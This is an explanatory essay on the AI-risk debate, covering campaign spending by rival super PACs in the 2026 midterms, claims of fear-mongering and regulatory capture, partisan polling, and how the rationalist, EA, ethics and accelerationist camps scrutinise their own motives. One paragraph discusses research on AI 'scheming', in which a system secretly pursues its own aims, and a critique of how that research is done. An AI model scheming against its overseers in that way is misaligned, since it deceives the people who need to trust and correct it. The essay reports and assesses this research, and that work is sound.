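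The other camps need the same scrutiny. Online harassers targeted Gebru after she left Google, for example, although it is seldom clear which side of the AI debate anonymous harassers are on. Accelerationists and ethicists less often share houses, employers and therapists, so they may have fewer opportunities to form high-control groups. A lone reader could still act on either camp's angriest posts.

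## What part do money and party politics play?

Each camp in the AI debate accuses the others of arguing for money or power. Such a motive doesn't make a claim false, but outsiders can check for it, because people who say things for money should stop when saying them starts to cost them money. Outsiders had plenty to check by the end of 2026, after two rival political networks, both funded largely by people who had made their money in technology, had spent more than $100 million on the American midterm elections.

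### Fear as advertising

The linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and the sociologist Alex Hanna think some warnings of extinction are a sales pitch. In their book *The AI Con*, quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, they accept that some people who sign statements about AI risk are sincere, but write that for others "the supposed danger of the systems is a splashy way to hype their power". They name Musk and Altman, who want investment in their companies, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, who they say wants money for his research centre.

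If they are right, the warnings should come mostly from people with something to sell, and should stop when they threaten sales. Some of the record fits this. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse. The decision got a great deal of press coverage, and OpenAI released the full model nine months later. Investors may also take a warning that AI could destroy humanity as a sign that it could do a lot of office work. The Dossier, writing from the right, says Anthropic's version of the fear helps promote a stock market flotation reportedly worth $2 trillion.

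Commercial interest does not easily explain the actions of two people who left AI companies and had no product to promote. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said he could keep them. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic in September 2026 and, McQue reports, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

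Caution has occasionally cost companies money too. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. The delay was good for Anthropic's image but very expensive.

This accusation fits MIRI poorly, because the group sells no AI and wants a treaty that would ruin AI investors. It does raise donations by warning of disaster, but charities that study earthquakes do the same.

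The warnings have also worked badly as advertising to the public. In the 2026 NBC exit poll cited in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Bender and Hanna may be right about some executives at some times, but their explanation doesn't work for people who keep warning after leaving the industry.

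### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle coined the phrase "Baptists and bootleggers" in 1983 for the two groups that gain from a ban on selling alcohol. Baptists want the ban because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers want it because it removes their legal competitors. Andreessen (2023) applied the idea to AI in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Fortune (2023) describes his Baptists as true believers and his bootleggers as people who could get rich from the rules. The Decoder reported that Andreessen wanted governments to stop big companies from using what he called "incorrect claims of AI risk" to form a protected cartel.

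His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, still makes this argument. On its website, the firm describes safety advocates as a mixture of idealists and opportunists, and says it built its own political programme in response. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made the same charge against Anthropic, saying it was running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

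The theory depends on the rules costing small companies a larger share of their revenue than large ones. Suppose a law requires every AI company to spend $5 million a year on safety reports. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01% of it on the reports, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. A large company that wanted to shut out rivals should therefore support rules that cost every company the same, and oppose exemptions for small ones.

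In most of the state fights, big AI companies have opposed safety laws, which counts against the claim that these laws benefit them. OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, although it covered only the most expensive models. New York's RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it, applied to AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied hard against state safety rules (Birnbaum, in *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*).

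The charge was more plausible in 2023, when Altman and Mark Zuckerberg were asking for regulation in general terms. Schneier on Security argued then that such rules would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the market leaders. It also reported that large American companies had asked the European Union to exempt their general-purpose AI from its tightest rules. Supporting regulation in general while resisting rules that would apply to them looks like ordinary self-interest.

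Anthropic is the harder case, because it has supported laws in New York and California. It already writes safety plans, so a law that makes its competitors write them too adds little to its own work. A worldwide slowdown might also preserve its place near the front. But its position has brought it into conflict with the government. Sacks attacked it while he was in the White House, and after Coxon resigned, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". A company that only wanted favours from the government would probably have agreed with it.

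Andreessen has financial interests on both sides of his argument. His firm invests in start-ups, which strict rules might hurt, but it also holds a large stake in OpenAI, which would gain from a cartel. Even if he is right about the bootleggers, he treats the Baptists in his analogy as sincere. The Dossier, which is at least as hostile, also describes most "doomers" as sincere.

### Who pays the researchers?

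Sacks also uses the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" to accuse donors from effective altruism (EA) of buying the field of AI safety. They did pay for much of it. The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start a centre for technology policy at Georgetown University. In February 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round.

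The people giving and receiving these grants sometimes had close personal ties. When Open Philanthropy announced the OpenAI grant, it disclosed that two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister. The disclosure was honest, but it was unlikely to reassure readers who already distrusted the field. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

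AI safety does not seem to exist only because of its donors. A field that did should shrink when they leave, but AI safety kept growing after Sam Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed. Hinton and Bengio were famous long before they took up the cause and didn't need anyone's grant. Members of a donor-dependent field should also avoid conclusions the donors dislike, but Open Philanthropy paid prizes to people who argued against its views.

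Donors can shape a field without changing anyone's mind, because a foundation that pays for alignment research will mostly attract people who already think alignment is a problem. The funding is therefore weak evidence about any one researcher's honesty, but it is a good reason not to treat the size of the field as evidence of danger.

AI ethics has donors as well. Gebru's institute, DAIR, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations that included Ford, MacArthur and Open Society. In October 2025 ten foundations promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve the public. Not all of this money will go to ethicists, but it makes them look less poorly funded compared with the EA-funded researchers.

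Researchers who depend on such money might go easy on whoever provides it. Gebru's departure from Google showed that this danger is real with corporate money, although she refused to give way. In 2021 the ethics conference FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship after the company also dismissed Margaret Mitchell. Foundations create a subtler problem, because one focused on inequality will tend to fund people who look for it, and a grantee who keeps finding that systems are fair may struggle to renew the grant.

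The best protection against this is a result that someone with the opposite interest can check. Joy Buolamwini and Gebru found that three companies' commercial programs misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women. The companies had good reason to look for faults in the study, but a second audit in 2019 found that all three had reduced their errors.

Accelerationists have the most obvious financial interest. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz are among the largest investors in AI companies. Jensen Huang made his fortune selling AI chips. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, also started a company that designs AI hardware.

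But having a large financial stake in AI doesn't reliably make someone want faster development. Amodei, Altman and Musk all had fortunes in AI when they endorsed a slower pace in September 2026. The Extropians made most of the accelerationists' arguments in the 1990s, when there was almost no AI to invest in. Wealth explains how accelerationists can spend so much on politics better than it explains their beliefs.

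### How the camps entered party politics

The Trump administration took a side early. Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in February 2025, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." The technology right then asked Congress to block state regulation of AI for ten years, which is known as pre-emption. Congress had passed almost no AI laws of its own, so blocking state laws would leave very little regulation.

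Pre-emption also split the right. Steve Bannon and Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn campaigned against it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The two sides of the right also disagree about how to respond to the threat of China. Bannon would rather cut China off from American AI than race it. He asked at a conference in September 2026 why Americans were "letting the Chinese Communist Party drive us".

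In August 2025, supporters of light regulation launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. Its main backers were Andreessen, Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has one arm for Republicans (American Mission), one for Democrats (Think Big) and a nonprofit that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors. In a press release (Leading the Future, 2025), the group said it supported candidates who wanted a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework".

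AI political spending was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes the plan as raising a huge sum, using it to punish a few opponents, and rewarding friends in both parties. This bipartisan approach annoyed the White House. Popular Information quotes a person familiar with Trump's thinking who called the hiring of a Democratic strategist "a slap in the face". Meta started its own super PAC to oppose state rules.

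The opposition was bipartisan too. Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, both former members of Congress, founded Public First to support candidates who wanted to regulate AI (Gold (2025), in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In February 2026 Anthropic, which Republicans often associate with effective altruism, gave $20 million to the group's nonprofit arm, Public First Action. One of its first advertising campaigns supported Blackburn, among the Senate's most conservative members, who was running for governor of Tennessee. The advertisements publicised her work on children's safety online.

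Many news organisations assumed that Anthropic's money was paying for election advertisements. In April Anthropic told the website Transformer that it had barred Public First from using the gift to influence federal elections. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* points out that this left it unclear who had paid for the $3.48 million that Public First's super PACs had spent by then. Public First, which wants AI companies to disclose more about their models, had been slow to disclose its own sources of money. Neither it nor Anthropic had corrected the reports, and the impression of a rich patron probably helped to attract other donors.

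| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter oversight of AI |
| Best-known backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | Anthropic |
| Reported fundraising | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

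The fundraising figures come from Scripps News in September, and the other figures come from NDTV Profit just after the election. They are less exact than they look. The Leading the Future network claimed $125 million, but its main committee told the Federal Election Commission that it received only $50.3 million in direct donations for 2025, according to HR NEWS. Public First's spending total is its own figure.

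### The race against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent about $8 million against him in the Democratic primary. In one advertisement, it said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried were backing him, which Popular Information found inaccurate. Bores had taken donations from people associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had given money to effective altruist groups before his arrest, but neither fact shows that groups he funded were backing Bores. The advertisement used Bores's connection with one of the AI camps as a reason for ordinary voters to distrust him.

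Bores lost in June and blamed AI "oligarchs". Yet Public First had spent $15 million to help him, nearly twice the $8 million Leading the Future spent to stop him. Leading the Future's spending may have hurt him badly, but the race is poor evidence that whoever spends most wins.

The victory also hurt the winners. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the super PAC, said in October that he wouldn't give again. A new group, Guardrails Alliance, had started in June to oppose networks like Leading the Future. Brockman and Conway evidently cared what their colleagues and their party thought of them, as well as about their investments. A win over a leading regulator should have encouraged donors to give more if they were only protecting their investments.

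### What the money achieved in November

Most of the advertisements hardly mentioned AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that quoted Trump's praise of Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and another that congratulated an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. A voter could have watched both without learning that the AI industry had paid for them. The election results are therefore a poor guide to what people think of either network's policies.

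| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group, over $4 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future, over $2 million for Byron Donalds | Donalds won, but supports state AI rules |
| Montana, House | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint, Guardrails Alliance against him | Flint lost |
| California, House | Public First, $3 million to a committee for Scott Wiener | Wiener won |
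| North Carolina, House | Public First, over $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee in the primary | Foushee won |
| Colorado, House | Public First for Manny Rutinel | Rutinel won |

Wiener wrote SB 1047, and Rutinel helped design Colorado's AI law, so two of the best-known state regulators will now sit in Congress. Graham's defeat was the industry's worst, because Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. NDTV Profit reports that the network and its ally spent $4.1 million on her, while *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* put the figure at $4.8 million.

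Leading the Future's candidates won about 85% of their races and Public First's about 59%, but the comparison is unfair because Leading the Future supported many people in safe seats who would have won anyway. According to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by The Intercept, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Spending on primaries makes sense because few people vote in them and a little-known candidate gains a lot from being on television. In one Montana primary, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after a super PAC that Brockman had funded spent $877,000 on advertisements for his opponent.

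The networks may not have bought much loyalty either. Besides Donalds, Leading the Future was a major supporter of Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who wants "federal guardrails" and says AI "could also destroy our kids". But the industry doesn't need a majority to block legislation. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it is much easier for a network to prevent legislation than to pass it.

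Both networks were also small compared with the largest donors. Fairshake spent $166 million, and Musk spent more than $445 million on the election, about half of it to help Republicans in Texas. He had said in September that Amodei was right about slowing down, but much of his money went to the party of a president who had refused to do so.

Campaigners on the winning side quickly said that AI had decided the election. Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats did very well, and many had campaigned against technology companies. Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio beat Republicans after campaigning partly on unease about data centres, and 43 cities voted to restrict them.

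Exit polls from CBS News (2026) suggest that voters were mostly angry about prices and about Trump. HR NEWS reports that people don't yet rank AI high among the issues that decide their votes, and that opposition to data centres has more to do with electricity bills than with abstract fears. Someone who votes against a data centre over electricity prices may have no opinion about superintelligence. Still, politicians now mention extinction in ordinary speeches. Jon Ossoff, who easily kept his Senate seat in Georgia, complained on election night that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own AI could wipe out humanity.

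### Is the public dividing by party?

The best evidence on this comes from a question Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021, about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the share who said "more concerned".

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
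|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | +7 |

In 2021, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. The two parties were equally worried in 2025, and by June 2026 Democrats were clearly more worried, though the gap was only half as wide as in 2021. Opinions about jobs have shifted in the same direction. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years. In 2026, 68% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats did.

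Nearly all the change in concern came from people with strong political views. Among liberal Democrats, concern rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while it fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. If people were reacting only to the technology, moderates should have changed too, since they use the same chatbots. The pattern fits the idea that committed supporters take their opinions from party leaders. It would also appear if liberals had some reason of their own for concern, having noticed that the people who control AI were funding Trump.

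Other polls from 2026 disagree about how wide the gap is, and part of the explanation is the wording.

- In July, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) found almost no gap. About 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society.
- In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a large one. The risks were "very serious" to 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans.

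These results are compatible. Nearly everyone sees some risk, but Democrats are more likely to feel strongly about it. A question that combines "somewhat" and "very" answers won't show this difference.

The gap may also have widened during the year. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Between the two polls, Trump rejected the executives' call for a slowdown, which gave his supporters a clear signal. But different companies ran the polls and worded the questions differently, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

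Pollsters seldom ask about extinction itself. In a YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they worried that some technology would end the human race. The parties differ noticeably, but far less than safety researchers and accelerationists do.

The parties also still want many of the same things. In the October poll, about eight in ten adults, including most people in each party, said it was very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The parties differ more on other priorities, with Republicans putting more weight on growth and competition with China and Democrats on the environment. By February 2026, Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). This is awkward for the party that now wants more regulation,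 though easy to understand while Trump is president.

Neither of the right's two factions represents Republican voters as a whole. Bannon and Hawley have been warning about AI while conservative Republicans have become less worried about it. The president supports the accelerationists, but very few voters do. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 10% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats were more excited than concerned about AI.

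## How do the communities examine their own motives?

Voters and journalists can check whether people in the AI debate profit from what they say. It is harder to tell whether someone fears AI because of the evidence or because all their friends do, and even that person may not know. Rationalists have written about this problem at great length. In 2007, when hardly anyone worked on AI safety, Yudkowsky published three essays on how groups go wrong, and rationalists still link to them.

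### Three warnings from 2007

*Politics is the Mind-Killer* compares political argument to war. Once people have picked a side, Yudkowsky writes, they treat arguments as soldiers, and criticising a bad argument for their own side feels like stabbing a comrade in the back. A standard exercise in AI research says that Quakers are pacifists and Republicans are not, then asks whether Richard Nixon, who was both, was a pacifist. The exercise is about reasoning from rules that conflict, but Yudkowsky complains that it also annoys any Republicans in the class. He doesn't tell people to be apolitical, but he recommends taking examples from the distant past, such as Louis XVI, and resisting the urge to get in a dig at the other party.

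Some readers treated the title as a ban on politics anyway. One of them called this odd for a forum about superintelligence, because a machine that served all of humanity would presumably leave every working politician with less money and status. In August 2025, someone still thought the EA Forum needed a post called "Politics is an EA blindspot".

In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, Yudkowsky argues that any group with an unusual goal, even a good one, drifts towards cultish behaviour unless its members keep working against it, just as a house warms up when you turn off the air conditioning. His main example is Wikipedia, whose top administrators had allegedly become obsessed with banning critics. He tells people to ask how much cultishness a group has and where, instead of whether it is a cult. In science, for example, they can ask how much a famous name helps a paper get into a journal,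 and how well hiding the name from reviewers works.

*Cultish Countercultishness* is about people who ask nervously whether a group is a cult. Yudkowsky thinks they want reassurance, which is too easy to get. They read that cults deprive their members of sleep, notice that their own group doesn't, and stop worrying. He recommends looking at each trait separately and judging an idea apart from its followers, since New Age talk about quantum physics isn't evidence against quantum physics. If a group deprives people of sleep or threatens dissenters with beatings, that is reason enough not to join, whether or not anyone calls it a cult. He also suspects that much of the nervousness is a fear of looking weird, because few people ask whether a political party's rally is a cult.

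This is good advice, but people find it hard to follow. One LessWrong user later defended the rationalists by taking the first list of ten cult warning signs that Google returned and arguing that it didn't fit them. But someone who had worked at Leverage said that the group houses, the hero-worship of Yudkowsky and the plan to take over the world with AI would all look cultish to an outsider.

A commenter on *EA may look like a cult and it's not just optics* did not accept the comparison with air conditioning. They doubted that an organisation with a few cultish traits tends to acquire more, and thought critics should simply name the practice they object to. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult* found no established academic definition of "cult". It was published anonymously so that its author's name would not be the first one people associated with the phrase "EA as a cult".

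The warnings did not prevent Leverage or the Zizians. Several people told Brennan that the Sequences, which include all three essays, supply the raw material for a cult. But Brennan credits Yudkowsky with surrounding himself with people who disagree with him and discouraging social isolation. Those habits probably protect people better than the essays do, because everyone in a group can agree with an essay about groupthink and still fall into it.

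### Are short timelines a scam?

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, who later wrote about her time at MIRI, published "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that people in AI were under pressure to say that human-level AI would arrive soon, because predictions of early success attract money, as they did for Japan's Fifth Generation project. An organisation can also say that its reasons are too dangerous to publish, which makes its forecast impossible to refute. Taylor also thought AI researchers discouraged public criticism of hype, citing their irritation with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that deep learning is enough for human-level AI. She admitted that she would have written a different post, or none, if the technical arguments for short timelines had convinced her.

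Scott Alexander objected to the word "scam". He thought Taylor was using it for honest statements by people with unconscious biases, and said she would be offended if he called her a liar and then explained that he only meant she was biased like everyone else. Other readers pointed out that there was pressure to favour long timelines as well as short ones. In 2019 long timelines were the respectable view, and researchers who remembered earlier busts worried that hype would cost the field its funding. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist whom Taylor had quoted, said she had taken him slightly out of context. She apologised and added a link to his reply.

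One reader suggested that a forecaster could address the problem of secret reasons by publishing her probabilities and saying how much they depend on arguments she won't share. If she says that 70% of her case rests on public evidence, outsiders can at least check that part.

Six years later, a participant returned to the discussion and admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. The boosters' incentives may have affected what they said, but they had been right that people underrated AI. Anyone who predicted AI's development from those incentives would have done badly.

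### Criticism and its price

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who studied existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, published "Democratising Risk". They argued that their field was dominated by a "techno-utopian approach", which combined transhumanism, longtermism and a form of utilitarianism that counts every possible future person. Because the field built these values into its definition of existential risk, they argued, a small and unrepresentative group was deciding which futures counted as a loss for everybody. They wanted researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of what an ideal future would be, and to let many more people take part in decisions about risk.

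Defenders can reply that opposing extinction doesn't require a theory about trillions of future people, since extinction would also kill everyone alive. That is a good answer for extinction but a weaker one for a lasting loss of humanity's prospects, because people have to decide which prospects matter.

The post that announced the paper got at least as much attention as the paper. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish, and that colleagues feared EA funders would stop supporting them and their institutions. They asked for whistleblower protection, more open funding decisions and less glorification of individual thinkers. Some of the colleagues who advised against publication may just have thought the paper was bad, but readers had no way to tell.

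In 2022 effective altruists held a contest for criticism of their own movement. It drew 341 entries, and the judges gave $120,000 to 31 of them. Jennifer Lin won one of the top prizes for a critique of Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, one of the movement's most influential documents. Critics complained that effective altruists had set the rules and chosen the winners. Scott Alexander argued that institutions enjoy sweeping criticism, which commits them to nothing, but resent being told that a particular person got a particular thing wrong.

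FTX collapsed about six weeks after the judges announced the winners. Entrants could find mistakes in published reports, but the movement's worst problem was in the private accounts of one of its largest donors, which they couldn't see. Paying strangers for essays is also different from continuing to employ a colleague who keeps criticising you, and it was the latter that Cremer and Kemp's colleagues had worried about.

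### Power and insularity

In July 2024 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued on LessWrong that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members intend. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, recruits students, prefers to hire people who share its worries, and wants to keep some research secret. Ngo pointed out that outsiders can't see members' intentions, so to them all this looks much the same as a deliberate attempt to gain power. It therefore provokes resistance, in which he included the accelerationist movement. He advised the community to care more about whether the public sees its actions as legitimate, and to choose competent people over people with the right opinions.

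Environmental groups and trade unions also raise money, lobby and recruit young people. Ngo accepted that nobody gets anything done without some power, but he thought AI safety went further in seeking it than most advocacy groups. He didn't measure the difference. Since then, Yudkowsky and Soares have taken their case to the public in a book, as Ngo might have wished, but Public First was slow to say where its election money came from.

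The Transformer article on insularity shows how the community's habits affect its research. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Newcomers to the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment for a living is not enough. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compared academics' old suspicion of alignment researchers to what you feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

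Researchers who skip peer-reviewed conferences usually say the process is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. These are fair reasons to skip a conference, but they don't explain why a researcher can't send a draft to an unfriendly expert and wait a week for a reply.

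One of the article's examples is research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own aims. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute compared this work to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Researchers who badly wanted the apes to talk had read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield's group saw the same danger in AI safety, where many of the papers come from a small, close-knit set of authors who already expect rogue AI. The group took the risk seriously and wanted better experiments, with proper comparison conditions.

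Research on ape language suggests that such experiments can lead researchers to give up a conclusion they hoped for. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee called Nim could make sentences. When he went through the videotapes, he saw that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made. Terrace changed his mind because he could check what he had hoped to find against a record.

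Transformer's article also discloses that Coefficient Giving, an EA funder, pays for most of Transformer's work and has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The funder evidently tolerates criticism of the field it supports, though a reader could also conclude that even the field's critics get their money from the same donor.

### What to do about hostile critics

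Most of these critics were friends or former friends of the community. In 2023, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, an EA Forum user complained of growing hostility from AI ethicists and asked whether the movement's habit of ignoring its critics was working. The user blamed this silence for the spread of the word "TESCREAL". The post argued that "if the other player in your game is constantly defecting ..." and suggested answering Torres publicly, calling out bullying and, in the worst cases, considering legal action.

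Another user replied that people should first work out how much loud critics matter. In this user's view, anyone who wants to do good and checks claims carefully would see through a hostile pundit, so it was better to get on with the work. Ignoring such critics saves a lot of time, but it leaves the people who most need an answer without one. A student who meets the TESCREAL thesis in a university course and finds no reply may reasonably think there isn't one.

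Both users treated the critics mainly as a reputation problem. The first admitted that the hostility might only seem to be growing because they had been looking for it, but still had the impression that it came mainly from the other side. Bristow and colleagues collected insults from both sides. A third user more usefully listed 17 people in or near AI ethics whose work they liked, including Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan. This user had never seen anyone from the other side make a similar list of safety researchers.

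### Do the other camps criticise themselves?

AI ethicists examine their own field mostly in academic papers. For "The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues read and labelled four years of papers from the FAccT and AIES conferences. They concluded that most had commendable goals but dealt only shallowly with the marginalised groups that AI harms. At FAccT the same year, Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft warned that corporate money was a conflict of interest for the conference, and drew a comparison with how medicine handles companies that pay for studies of their own products.

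In 2021, the historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its technology but treats them as reasons for alarm. He noted that academics gain from this too, because a frightening technology attracts grants and readers. Ethicists make a similar complaint about people who warn of extinction, but Vinsel was writing about critics of technology in general.

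Birhane's group and Young's both faulted AI ethicists for falling short of their own ideals. They wanted more attention to marginalised people and less corporate influence, which most people in the field already favoured. It is harder to find an ethicist who asks whether dislike of Silicon Valley makes colleagues too quick to dismiss existential risk. Many internal critics of AI safety also appeal to their community's existing views, saying that it isn't worried enough, but Taylor and Ngo questioned beliefs and strategies that their own community was fond of.

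Examples from accelerationists are scarcer still, perhaps partly because they tend to argue in short posts. The best-known friendly criticism is "My techno-optimism", a 2023 essay by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He shared much of the accelerationists' enthusiasm but wanted to speed up defensive technologies first, such as vaccines and computer security, because he thought AI might kill everyone. Buterin was not a typical accelerationist, since he had also been a very large donor to the Future of Life Institute, and he criticised the movement's direction more than its motives. In his essay about Baptists and bootleggers, Andreessen sorts his opponents by motive but does not consider which group an investor in AI like himself would belong to.

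Sceptics question themselves a little more. *AI-Doom* (2022), a blog post, calls belief in AI doom "cult" behaviour but then questions the word. The writer isn't sure what it means, and mentions the argument that a religion is just a cult that has gained social standing. If so, calling the belief a cult is little evidence that it is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's joint statement with the *AI 2027* team was more demanding, because they had to say publicly where their opponents had a point.

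Asking others to examine their motives is much easier than examining your own. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* predicts a crash far larger than the collapse of FTX, and expresses hope that it will make effective altruists reconsider their belief that AGI is near. That would be a reasonable response to a crash, but it would be equally reasonable to ask people who expect the crash what they will reconsider if it doesn't come.

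### Why introspection is not enough

In 2002 Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described the "bias blind spot", the tendency to see bias in other people more readily than in oneself. On average, the students and airport travellers they surveyed thought themselves less prone to common biases than the typical American, their classmates or their fellow travellers. In a follow-up, students rated their own qualities and then read that most people rate themselves too highly. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63% still said their ratings were accurate, and another 13% thought they had been too modest.

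Clever people may be just as prone as others to the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested this in 2012 with well-known reasoning errors, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. People with higher cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's and, if anything, slightly larger. Those who had no blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors.

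A clever person who rates herself less biased than average may be right about some errors, so a gap between the two ratings doesn't prove that she is fooling herself. The participants also hadn't spent years reading about biases, as many rationalists have, or looking for bias in data, as many ethicists have. Such training might help, but it might also give people more faults to find in their opponents, as Yudkowsky warned in another 2007 essay, "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People".

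In 2007, Emily Pronin and Matthew Kugler found a likely reason people think they are less biased than others. People judge others by their actions but judge themselves by looking inward, where a biased person usually finds only sincere reasons. Participants stopped claiming to be less biased than others after reading about how much of the mind's work is unconscious. A researcher who asks herself whether she fears AI because her friends do will probably remember only the arguments that convinced her. She would learn more by checking whether she has ever held an unpopular opinion about AI for more than a month.

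### Bets, scores and disclosures

Outside checks can work even when people don't understand their own motives. For example, people who bet publicly on their views have to pay if they are wrong, and several people in the AI debate have made or offered such bets.

| People | Terms | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Yudkowsky (2017) | Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky pays back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030 | Depends on interest rates |
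| A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, to someone who gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027 | The believer wins $3,000 or loses $1,000 | 25% |
| Marcus and Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI (2024) | If AI can do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 | 91% |

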